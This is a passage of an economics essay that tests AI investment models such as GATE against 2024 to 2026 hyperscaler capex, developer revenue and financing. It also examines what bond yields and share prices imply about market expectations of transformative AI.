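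That assumes companies also buy too few chips. If research budgets alone fall to a quarter of the best level, the delay is only about three months in the earlier example where companies have to pay for better algorithms and spending triples every year. Golub's expectation of large effects would be more plausible if spending grew slowly, since more of the progress would then have to come from algorithms.

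Market structure therefore explains at most part of the difference between GATE's planner and real companies. In the simplest example, the jump from $0.4 trillion to $25 trillion made a difference of three years, and a fourfold shortfall in investment accounts for one of them. A race has the opposite effect and could cancel that delay, as the 19 months in the two-firm example illustrate.

The comparison changes once the planner counts the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is anywhere near Gan's figures, the best arrival date is years later than the market's, and companies are already investing too much. GATE can't be used to test this, because faster progress carries no risk of catastrophe in the model.

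*GATE* lists a version of its model with markets as future work. That version would produce interest rates and wages, so its account of the economy could at least be checked against real data before full automation arrives. With GATE's default household, the interest rate in a competitive market would be 5% plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person, or about 8% if that growth is 2% a year and 34% if it is 20%.

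In GATE, wages would rise before they fell. Its production formula implies that average pay would rise by about 80%, in line with output, if AI could do unlimited work on 30% of tasks and workers moved freely to the rest. At full automation, a worker could earn no more than it costs to run an AI that does the same job. If AI took over a third of all tasks and neither wages nor interest rates rose much, economists would have good reason to reject this part of the model long before the arrival date it predicts.

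## What companies spent from 2024 to 2026, and how they paid for it

Wages and interest rates may take years to react to AI, but companies report their data-centre spending every quarter. Researchers can already use these reports to test the investment rules, as long as they decide beforehand what each rule predicts. Otherwise, they could make almost any figure fit by choosing a convenient time lag or definition of "AI revenue".

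### What each rule predicts

| | GATE's planner | Reinvestment rule | Preset trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: how much do companies spend? | A fifth or more of world output from the first year | A steady multiple of AI revenue | The starting amount, growing at the chosen rate |
| Timing: does capex lead revenue? | It leads by years | It follows revenue, or sales already under contract | No link |
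| Response: do revenue surprises change plans? | Only if they reveal something about the technology | Yes, in both directions | No, except for a jump at a threshold |
| Funding: does spending exceed cash flow? | It can exceed AI income by any amount | No in the strict version; with lending, by a fixed multiple | No prediction |

A planner with perfect foresight is never surprised, so the response test applies only to the version in which the planner is uncertain. How a company funds its spending is the weakest evidence about foresight, because it depends on the company's cash and credit as well as its beliefs.

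### The five largest builders

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the spending on AI infrastructure. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) took the figures up to June from company filings and forecasts to infer how much productivity these companies expect from AI. The last column gives the companies' plans, which Fitzgerald compiled at the end of October.

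| Capex, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as of June | 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | no update |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 795 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

(The October total uses the middle of each range and Oracle's June figure.)

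The five companies spent about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, so the increase began in 2024. In 2026, their spending as a share of GDP passed the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which was about 1.5%. This comparison slightly overstates the size of the present boom because the companies also build outside the United States.

The totals also exaggerate the growth. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, while Wachter and Wachter's come to $219 billion for the same four. Leases and Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June, probably explain most of the difference. Spending by the four grows 2.9-fold in two years if Fitzgerald's 2024 figure is used, and 3.3-fold if Wachter and Wachter's is used.

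Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. If the $150 billion spent in 2023 is a fair measure of ordinary annual spending, the AI part was about $76 billion in 2024, $231 billion in 2025 and $645 billion in 2026, roughly tripling each year.

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a higher total from the market-research firm TrendForce. In October 2026 TrendForce expected nine companies to spend $957 billion that year, up 106%, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. It forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027. The nine are the five American companies plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. The extra $160 billion includes spending by the four Chinese companies and probably reflects some differences in how analysts treat leases and financial years. Wachter and Wachter's totals leave out xAI and four smaller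 companies, such as CoreWeave, that build data centres and rent out the computing. By their count, these five spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025.

Rising equipment prices inflate all these totals. Memory chips became much more expensive in early 2026, and a company that pays more for the same servers reports more capex without gaining any computing power. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment. If all five companies spend the same share and this equipment costs 20% more than in 2025 (an illustrative figure), $795 billion buys what $709 billion would have bought a year earlier, and real growth in 2026 is 86% instead of 109%.

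This matters for timelines because the arrival date depends on how much computing power the spending buys. With equipment prices up 20%, GATE's yearly gain of 27.5% in computing per dollar would shrink to about 6%. A modeller who took capex from company reports and the 27.5% from GATE would overestimate how much computing power companies had bought.

### Revenue at three levels

AI developers often quote run rates, which far exceed what a fast-growing company has earned over the year. Amodei's figure of $9 billion to $10 billion for Anthropic in 2025 fits the run rate at the end of the year. The company's revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times that of 2024, according to Dina's *We must pay Google the difference* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to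 $13.07 billion in 2025.

Better accounts are available for 2026. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock-market listing, on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17.0 billion for the third, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. First-quarter revenue was about $4.7 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion for the second quarter and $10 billion for the third, and OpenAI's growth rate implies about $5.7 billion for the first.

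Together the two companies sold about $56 billion in nine months. If they just maintain their latest run rates, they will reach roughly $88 billion for the year. The sum mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. The difference affects a lot of money, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

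The next level is cloud revenue. Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions together sold about $151 billion in 2024 and $187 billion in 2025, according to their annual reports, though not all of it was from AI. This total excludes Microsoft, which seldom gives a dollar figure for Azure. The widest level is cash flow from operations, which totaled about $470 billion in 2024 and $577 billion in 2025 for all five builders, according to their annual reports.

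| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of OpenAI and Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $17.7 billion | about $88 billion |
| Capex of the five builders as a multiple of those sales | 55 | 22 | 9 |
| Cloud sales of Amazon and Google | $151 billion | $187 billion | $77 billion (third quarter) |
| Capex of Amazon and Google as a multiple of those sales | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 (third quarter) |
| Capex of the builders as a share of their operating cash flow | 48% | 66% | about 90% (four builders, year to September) |

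The 90% figure is an estimate. Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion of capex in the first nine months of 2026 and $62 billion of free cash flow over twelve months. The calculation assumes the four companies spent at least as much in the fourth quarter of 2025 as in the third.

### Level: far below the planner, and no steady multiple

The investment path of GATE's planner is far too high as a prediction of spending. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, about 54 times what TrendForce's nine companies invested. The companies' total for 2026 is still less than 1% of gross world product. If it kept growing by 60% a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would reach $25 trillion around the end of 2033.

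The simple reinvestment rule implies that revenue and spending grow at the same pace in the long run. But the developers' sales grew about 4.3-fold in 2025 and fivefold in 2026, while capex grew 1.7-fold and 2.1-fold, so capex fell from 55 times their sales in 2024 to 9 times in 2026. The fit is somewhat better without the $150 billion of ordinary spending, as the multiple then falls from 19 to 13 to 7. By contrast, spending rose each year relative to both cloud sales and total cash flow.

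Someone could get a constant ratio by combining the three measures, but only by choosing the combination after seeing the data. A more reasonable defence of a constant ratio is that the AI market was tiny in 2024 and the ratio hasn't had time to settle. If the developers' sales triple in 2027 and capex grows by 60%, the ratio of capex to sales will fall to about 5, so it would still be changing.

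Davidson's preset path was also wrong, but too low. He expected spending on chips to grow at a continuous rate of 20% to 22% a year, and would have been surprised by more than 40%. On the same measure, the five companies' capex grew by 52% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to Davidson, because AI companies also took chip-making capacity from other buyers, so the world's total spending on chips grew more slowly than the five companies' capex. The most accurate forecast would have come from the crudest method, which was to assume that capex would grow as fast in 2026 as it had in 2025 (69% in ordinary annual terms). That would have given $644 billion for 2026, about a fifth too little.

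### Timing: capex came first, but contracts came before it

In 2024 the five builders raised their capital spending by $76 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $4 billion in sales that year, so no reinvestment rule based on developers' sales can explain the increase. The builders also decided on this spending earlier, since a data centre takes a year or more to build.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $295 billion in 2025. In January 2026 they planned to spend about $505 billion that year, and by October they had raised that to about $560 billion. Roughly four-fifths of the increase over 2025 was in their plans before Anthropic's sales took off in the spring. But the developers' sales had already quadrupled in 2025, and the January plans may have been a response to that. Spending and sales both rose steeply, and with only three annual figures for each, almost any assumed delay between them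 would fit the data.

Contracts between cloud companies and developers make it even harder to tell whether capex comes before revenue or after it. Suppose a developer signs a contract in 2026 to rent $10 billion of computing a year from 2028. The cloud company builds the data centre in 2027, and the developer's customers start paying in 2028. The capex comes a year before the cloud company's sales, which looks like foresight, but a year after the signed contract, which looks like reinvestment. The cloud company only has to predict that the developer will pay. The developer makes the prediction about AI, but the resulting spending appears in the cloud company's capex.

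Such contracts are now large enough to affect total spending. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon will spend $285 billion in 2027, partly because OpenAI has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and Anthropic has agreed to use 5. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and must pay the difference if it uses less. Anthropic can pay only if its own sales keep growing or investors keep buying its shares, so the commitment is an indirect bet on AI for Google as well as expected revenue.

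Cloud revenue can be misleading as a guide to who paid for data centres. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's audited figures, reports that the company paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, $4 billion more than OpenAI's entire revenue. Comparing Microsoft's capital spending with its cloud sales would suggest that customers paid for the data centres, but part of the money came from investors who had bought OpenAI shares in the hope of future profits.

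Meta's spending is easier to interpret because it rents out little computing power and has no large developer as a customer. It told investors that its Muse AI is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse would then become profitable once its sources of revenue had grown large enough. Meta is therefore spending ahead of revenue based on a technical forecast, but the forecast covers one product over a few years and is much narrower than a plan for full automation.

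### Response: good news raised plans a little, and bad news has not lowered them

Strong sales gave the builders a reason to raise their spending plans during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue grew 2.6-fold between the first and third quarters, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their capex plans for the year by 11%. A reinvestment rule predicts a larger increase, but the companies may have been unable to add much more within the year if land, power and buildings all take longer to secure.

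Plans for 2027 are a better guide. TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%, which adds roughly $100 billion, and Fitzgerald expects the four largest companies to spend about $1 trillion combined. Higher equipment prices may account for some of that.

Developers can react faster by renting. Anthropic, which had underestimated its sales, bought more computing within months. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year ones, according to its filing. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic's long-term commitment to Google also grew, from $111.1 billion in the draft filing that Reuters saw in September to $114.5 billion in late October and $121.3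 billion a week later.

Bad news is a harder test, but there has been less of it. In October, OpenAI reported a $50 billion run rate, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Reports differ on what the higher figure measured, so the surprise may have been smaller. A few weeks later, Amazon and Alphabet left their capex plans for the year unchanged, and Meta raised the lower end of its range. Only Microsoft lowered its plan, because of late deliveries.

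The builders seem to have kept spending despite one customer's disappointing quarter, but this is weak evidence of foresight because Anthropic was growing quickly at the same time, so AI sales as a whole had not disappointed. Contracts also slow any reaction, since a company that can't cancel will keep spending after bad news whatever it believes about the future. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's October filing, of which 70% by value cannot be cancelled.

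In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported a clearer shortfall, with OpenAI's run rate flat for two months and its quarterly performance nearly 20% below its own projections. The builders usually publish their plans for the year in late January or early February, so the evidence on this question will be much better by the spring of 2027.

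### Funding: cash first, then everyone else's money

For most of the period the builders paid for their data centres out of their own businesses. In 2024 they used less than half of their operating cash flow. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a shortage of cash set the pace. In the expression min(W, R + X, P), income R alone was about twice what they spent, so the limit must have been either how much they wanted to build or how fast suppliers could deliver. (Shareholders also expect dividends and share buybacks, so not all of the cash was free.)

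By the autumn of 2026 that margin had nearly gone. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, though a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale made it worse. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a projection by an analyst at the research firm Arete that the four largest builders will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses bring in. The spending figure already looks low, because plans for 2026 and Fitzgerald's estimate for 2027 alone come to more than $1.7 trillion.

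Companies differ a good deal in how they pay for AI spending. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) contrasts Microsoft, whose cash flow was well above forecasts, with rivals that rely increasingly on capital markets. Oracle is the extreme case, with a capex forecast of $65 billion, almost as large as its yearly revenue of $67 billion. In February it announced a plan to raise about $50 billion through debt and new shares.

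Leases let a company use a data centre that somebody else has paid for. Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Meta owns a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Meta's share of the cost is about $8 billion, and outside investors must provide the other $33 billion. Much of the money for projects like these comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of going through banks or the bond market. Capex figures for the five builders exclude most of this spending, so the total is higher, and depends more on outside investors, than it appears from Meta's or Microsoft's accounts.

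The developers have always spent more than their revenue, although Anthropic now comes close to covering its costs. OpenAI's costs were 3.4 times its revenue in 2024 and 2.6 times in 2025, when it spent $34 billion, according to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's costs were still about twice its revenue, excluding some items such as stock-based pay. Anthropic's costs were 2.8 times its revenue in 2025 but almost equal to it in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

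Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, well above its capex of $482 million. But it also has about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Spread evenly over ten years, these would come to about $90 billion a year, not much more than its revenue run rate of $81 billion in October. Anthropic could pay for them without growing tenfold, but it can't afford a lasting fall in sales.

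Developers cover most of the gap between what they earn and what they spend or promise by selling new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November could add $68.5 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That would bring the total to about $255 billion, nearly three times the two companies' sales for the year. A strict reinvestment rule cannot account for this much outside money, and a looser rule, in which investors supply some multiple of revenue, can do so only because the multiple isn't set in advance.

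Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chipmaker AMD and other technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of the shares in Anthropic's listing, well over a third of the total. Anthropic buys computing from several of them. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, and at that rate $26 billion would pay for more than a year. Suppliers can also borrow to provide the equipment Anthropic uses. Anthropic has about $161 billion of equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom, which has sought $60 billion of debt to pay for the chips.

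Circular financing of this kind weakens supplier revenue as evidence of demand, although the data centres are real and a supplier that buys shares can lose its money like any other investor. The problem has probably shrunk since 2025, when OpenAI paid a single supplier more than it received from all its customers. In the first nine months of 2026, the two developers received about $56 billion from customers, more than twice what the suppliers invested in Anthropic's listing.

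If outside funding stopped, developers would not have to cut their spending at once. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If that is roughly the cash it uses, the $122 billion would cover eleven such quarters. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing. The smaller companies that borrow to build data centres have much less time, and several of them were already worried about rising interest rates in November.

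## What spending and market prices reveal about expectations

A company's accounts show how much it spent on data centres, but not how much it hoped to earn from them. Economists can estimate this by assuming that the company invests rationally and calculating what it must believe for its spending to make sense. Wachter and Wachter did this in June 2026 for the five largest builders. Other economists have similarly used bond and share prices to infer how much growth investors expect.

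### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output is

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity and α is one third. AI capital loses 25% of its value a year, and investors in AI require a 15% return. Companies therefore add capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover both:

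α × (z / K)^(1 − α) = 0.15 + 0.25

The right-hand side is constant, so the ratio of z to K is constant too, and the best capital stock is proportional to productivity. If companies triple their capital, they must believe productivity has tripled. The required return cancels out of this comparison, so the answer is the same whether investors want 10% or 15%.

The five builders spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, they had a stock of 155 / 0.25, or $620 billion. For 2024 to 2027, Wachter and Wachter put their total spending at $2,452 billion, including an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. In the model, companies expand to the new level in the first year and then maintain it for three years. If m is the factor by which they expand,

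2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

and so

m = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

Replacing old equipment costs $155 billion, expanding the stock costs $1,047 billion, and maintaining the larger stock costs $1,250 billion. The builders are therefore acting as if productivity in the AI sector had risen about 2.7-fold.

The figure is rough. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, it would be 2.4. If half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and that half continued unchanged, it would be 4.4. The real builders also spent most of the money late in the period, so less of their equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding up their spending year by year gives a final stock of about $2.2 trillion, 3.5 times the original. Accounting for rising equipment prices would lower the figure, because the model treats every dollar as if it bought the same amount of capital.

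In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter said that the companies' earnings have to rise by roughly the same factor by 2030 to justify the investment. Her impression was that such increases are rare but not unprecedented for companies of this size.

### Two coin flips

The AI sector made up only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds just 5.4% to GDP by 2030. The paper's more dramatic results come from an added assumption, which is that there is a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

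| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 percentage points for the last scenario, but its abstract and results give 58.)

The spending data do not support a 50% yearly chance of another boom over any other probability. Wachter said on the call that nobody knows whether more booms will come, and that a coin flip is the best way to represent this. But a coin flip is a strong assumption when each boom is so large. AI adds 26% to GDP on average across the three scenarios, and only about a fifth of that comes from the boom inferred from spending. The average would be 16% if the yearly chance were 30%, and 8.5% if it were 10%.

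The coin flips also have to stop after two years. An even chance of a 2.7-fold rise means expected growth of about 85% a year. If that growth continued indefinitely, AI companies would have infinite value at a discount rate of 15%.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom in the years after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at about 94 times yearly dividends. With a real discount rate of about 8%, that price implies dividend growth of about 7% a year after inflation, which a 4% yearly chance of a boom would produce. This calculation attributes all the expected growth to AI, including whatever companies would have achieved without it. Share buybacks also raise dividends per share by reducing the number of shares.

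### Different beliefs behind the same spending

The calculation treats spending from 2024 to 2027 as a response to a rise in productivity that happened before 2024. On the call, Wachter described the companies as catching up with a boom that has "essentially already occurred". In the model, the companies see almost no chance of another boom before 2028 and do not anticipate the coin flips, which the paper describes as unrealistic. The 2.7-fold figure is therefore not evidence that companies foresee further automation.

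They may foresee it all the same. The model allows companies to build for a boom that they think might come next year. If p is its probability and b is its size, the best capital stock is larger by a factor of

(1 − p + p × b^(2/3))^1.5

This makes it possible to find other beliefs that would justify the same 2.69-fold expansion:

| Rise in productivity so far | What companies expect each year for the next |
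|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | No further rise |
| 1.9-fold | 50% chance of another 1.9-fold rise |
| None | 50% chance of a 4.9-fold rise |
| None | 14% chance of a 22-fold rise |

Wachter and Wachter treat Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. They estimate the total at about $52 trillion a year, or 22 times the AI sector's output after 2027. Reaching that level would take about three more booms, one more than in the singularity scenario.

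In the first row of the table, companies only react to what has happened, and in the last, they are building for something close to full automation. Total spending can't show which is true, but it does limit how likely companies can think the 22-fold rise is. If they were sure of it, they would want about $14 trillion of capital even if productivity had not yet risen at all. If they are spending as much as they want to, they see at most about a 14% chance of such a rise in the coming year.

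That limit applies only to the coming year. Companies in the basic model can expand instantly, so a company that was certain of full automation in 2032 would wait until 2031 to build for it. Real data centres take longer to build, so companies have to plan further ahead. But chips wear out too quickly to be worth buying six years early, so a company could spend little today and still firmly believe that full automation will arrive in the 2030s.

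The method also assumes that companies can spend as much as they want. It infers beliefs from W, the amount investors want to spend, in the expression min(W, R + X, P). If a shortage of money or chips holds spending below W, companies expect a rise of more than 2.7-fold.

### Bubbles, races and caution

Wachter and Wachter point out that their method shows what managers believe about productivity, and managers can be wrong. Telecommunications companies, for example, laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. A listener on the call asked whether the paper assumes that investment is rational, and Wachter agreed that it does. If managers were only copying one another, their spending would reveal little even about their beliefs.

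A race between companies could also inflate the estimate. To check, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The required rise in productivity is large for every company, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But a race could still inflate these figures. If five equal companies each expected to take over the business of two rivals, with no improvement in AI, each would triple its capital. The formula would then give a threefold rise in productivity that none of them expected.

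An estimate of a company's beliefs based on its spending is too pessimistic when the company invests less than those beliefs would justify. Managers who avoid risk or prefer a quiet life underinvest in this way, and a company with market power may do so to keep prices high.

The timing of the spending is harder to reconcile with the model. With standard adjustment costs, a company responds to a single jump in productivity by investing a lot at first and then less each year. The builders instead raised their spending by a larger percentage each year. Wachter and Wachter therefore leave adjustment costs out of the main calculation. They assume that from 2029 on, companies close a third of the gap to their ideal capital stock each year.

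Spending might accelerate because managers get more good news every year, because suppliers need time to expand, or because growing AI revenue pays for more. The last is a reinvestment rule. A model with one past jump and no account of funding can't distinguish it from the other two, which matters when choosing an investment rule.

### What interest rates rule out

Interest rates depend on the expectations of savers, a larger group than the managers of five companies. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider two extreme outcomes: economic growth above 30% a year and human extinction. People who expect to become far richer or die soon have little reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings, so expecting either outcome should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

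Some data support the link between real interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey forecasts from 89 countries give similar results. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

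Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its normal historical range. He thought this ruled out any strong expectation of 30% growth soon. He said growth of 5% a year would also be astounding, but hard to detect from interest rates.

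The argument is also weaker against a small chance of 30% growth than against near-certainty. Suppose investors see a probability q that AI will transform the world long before a 30-year bond matures. In that future the bond is worth almost nothing to them, because they are either so rich that the money hardly matters or dead. The bond's price therefore falls by about the fraction q, and its yearly yield rises by

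−ln(1 − q) / 30

A 10% chance of full automation adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield, while a 25% chance adds 1 point, a 50% chance adds 2.3 and a 90% chance adds 7.7. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and central-bank policy. Nobody could pick out a 0.35-point effect among changes that large. But a rate of 2.75% does show that investors, unlike GATE's planner, aren't certain of full automation.

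Several newer models suggest that even a strong belief in AI-driven growth might not raise interest rates much. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 4% yearly chance of a boom raises the interest rate on safe loans only from 3.6% to 4.2%, even when AI makes up nearly the whole economy. Expected growth pushes the rate up because people save less, but uncertainty holds it down because cautious people want safe assets. The extra return investors demand on shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

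In Caleb Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer because their labour is worth less, so they save more.

The effect of expected growth on saving also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have little reason to save if they expect growth to bring ten times as much of today's goods, but they may want to save if they expect it to bring new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life.

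*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) draws on the economist Eugene Fama's point that any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to calculate what the price should be. If interest rates stay low, investors may doubt that AI will transform the economy, or the model that links growth to rates may be wrong.

### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields over a few weeks are easier to connect with AI news than the level of yields is. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15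 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate good news from bad. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. When measured over 15 trading days on each side of a release, a fall this large would occur around random dates less than 1% of the time, after correcting for the many bonds tested. The evidence is weaker for windows twice as long, and the effect is no longer significant in one of the two main tests.

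Chow and colleagues' theory seems to predict the opposite. In a simple version of that theory, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30. Alternatively, each would have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi accept that these effects look surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

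Maresca's is one of them. In another, by the economist Ricardo Caballero, AI enriches people who already save a large share of their wealth, and their extra savings push interest rates down. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debt. According to their figures in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026), one extra percentage point of productivity growth would raise the debt's fundamental value by 108%, while one point less would lower it by 87%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, even uncertainty about growth would make the debt more valuable.

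If safer government debt were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should also fall around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this. They could not decide between the remaining explanations, which imply quite different things about expected growth.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would make sense if investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves, though neither study tests this directly.

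The falls also can't simply be added up. Thirty falls of 0.1 points would come to 3 points, yet by March 2026 the 30-year real rate was at its highest in at least two decades. Some of the falls may have reversed after six weeks, or other forces may have outweighed them. The results are good evidence that AI news affects bond prices, but not that investors expect full automation, since a modest change in expected growth, savings or government finances could have the same effect.

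### Share prices and investors who disagree

Expectations about AI are harder to infer from share prices across the whole market than from interest rates. Chow and colleagues note that a risk of extinction lowers share prices, while faster growth pushes them up by raising future profits and down by raising the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

Higher interest rates can lower share prices relative to dividends by more than faster dividend growth raises them. This happens with GATE's default household, whose interest rate climbs steeply with growth. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption, shares should cost about 17 times yearly dividends when growth is 2%, but only 7 times when growth is 20%. In Wachter and Wachter's model of interest rates, the two effects cancel exactly, and the value of the whole economy stays at 49.5 times yearly consumption in every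 scenario. An investor who fully expected the singularity scenario would therefore pay the same multiple as one who didn't expect it at all.

Shares in a single AI company are different, because its profits could grow much faster than the economy. But a high share price may reflect a wish for insurance. Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers investors for whom rapid AI progress would be a personal disaster. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might buy shares in AI companies because the shares would pay off if that happened, even if their price made them a poor investment on average.

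The S&P 500 and NVIDIA's shares did not move much differently around the 30 model releases than around random dates. Shareholders may have learned little about future profits from the releases, or expected profits and discount rates may have risen together.

Some investors could be convinced that full automation is near without any of these prices showing it. They could profit by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5.75%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose 58% of its value. The bet would pay off once other investors started to believe in full automation, even before it arrived, which is a good reason to take the bond market's calm seriously. But that might take years, and the profit would be largest in a future where investors had the least use for money. Most would probably prefer to buy shares in AI companies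 or fund new ones. Halperin noted that believers in San Francisco are already moving tens of billions of dollars because of such views. That is enough to build data centres, but it is small compared with US government debt, which is larger than the country's yearly output and whose price depends mostly on people who have not bet on full automation.
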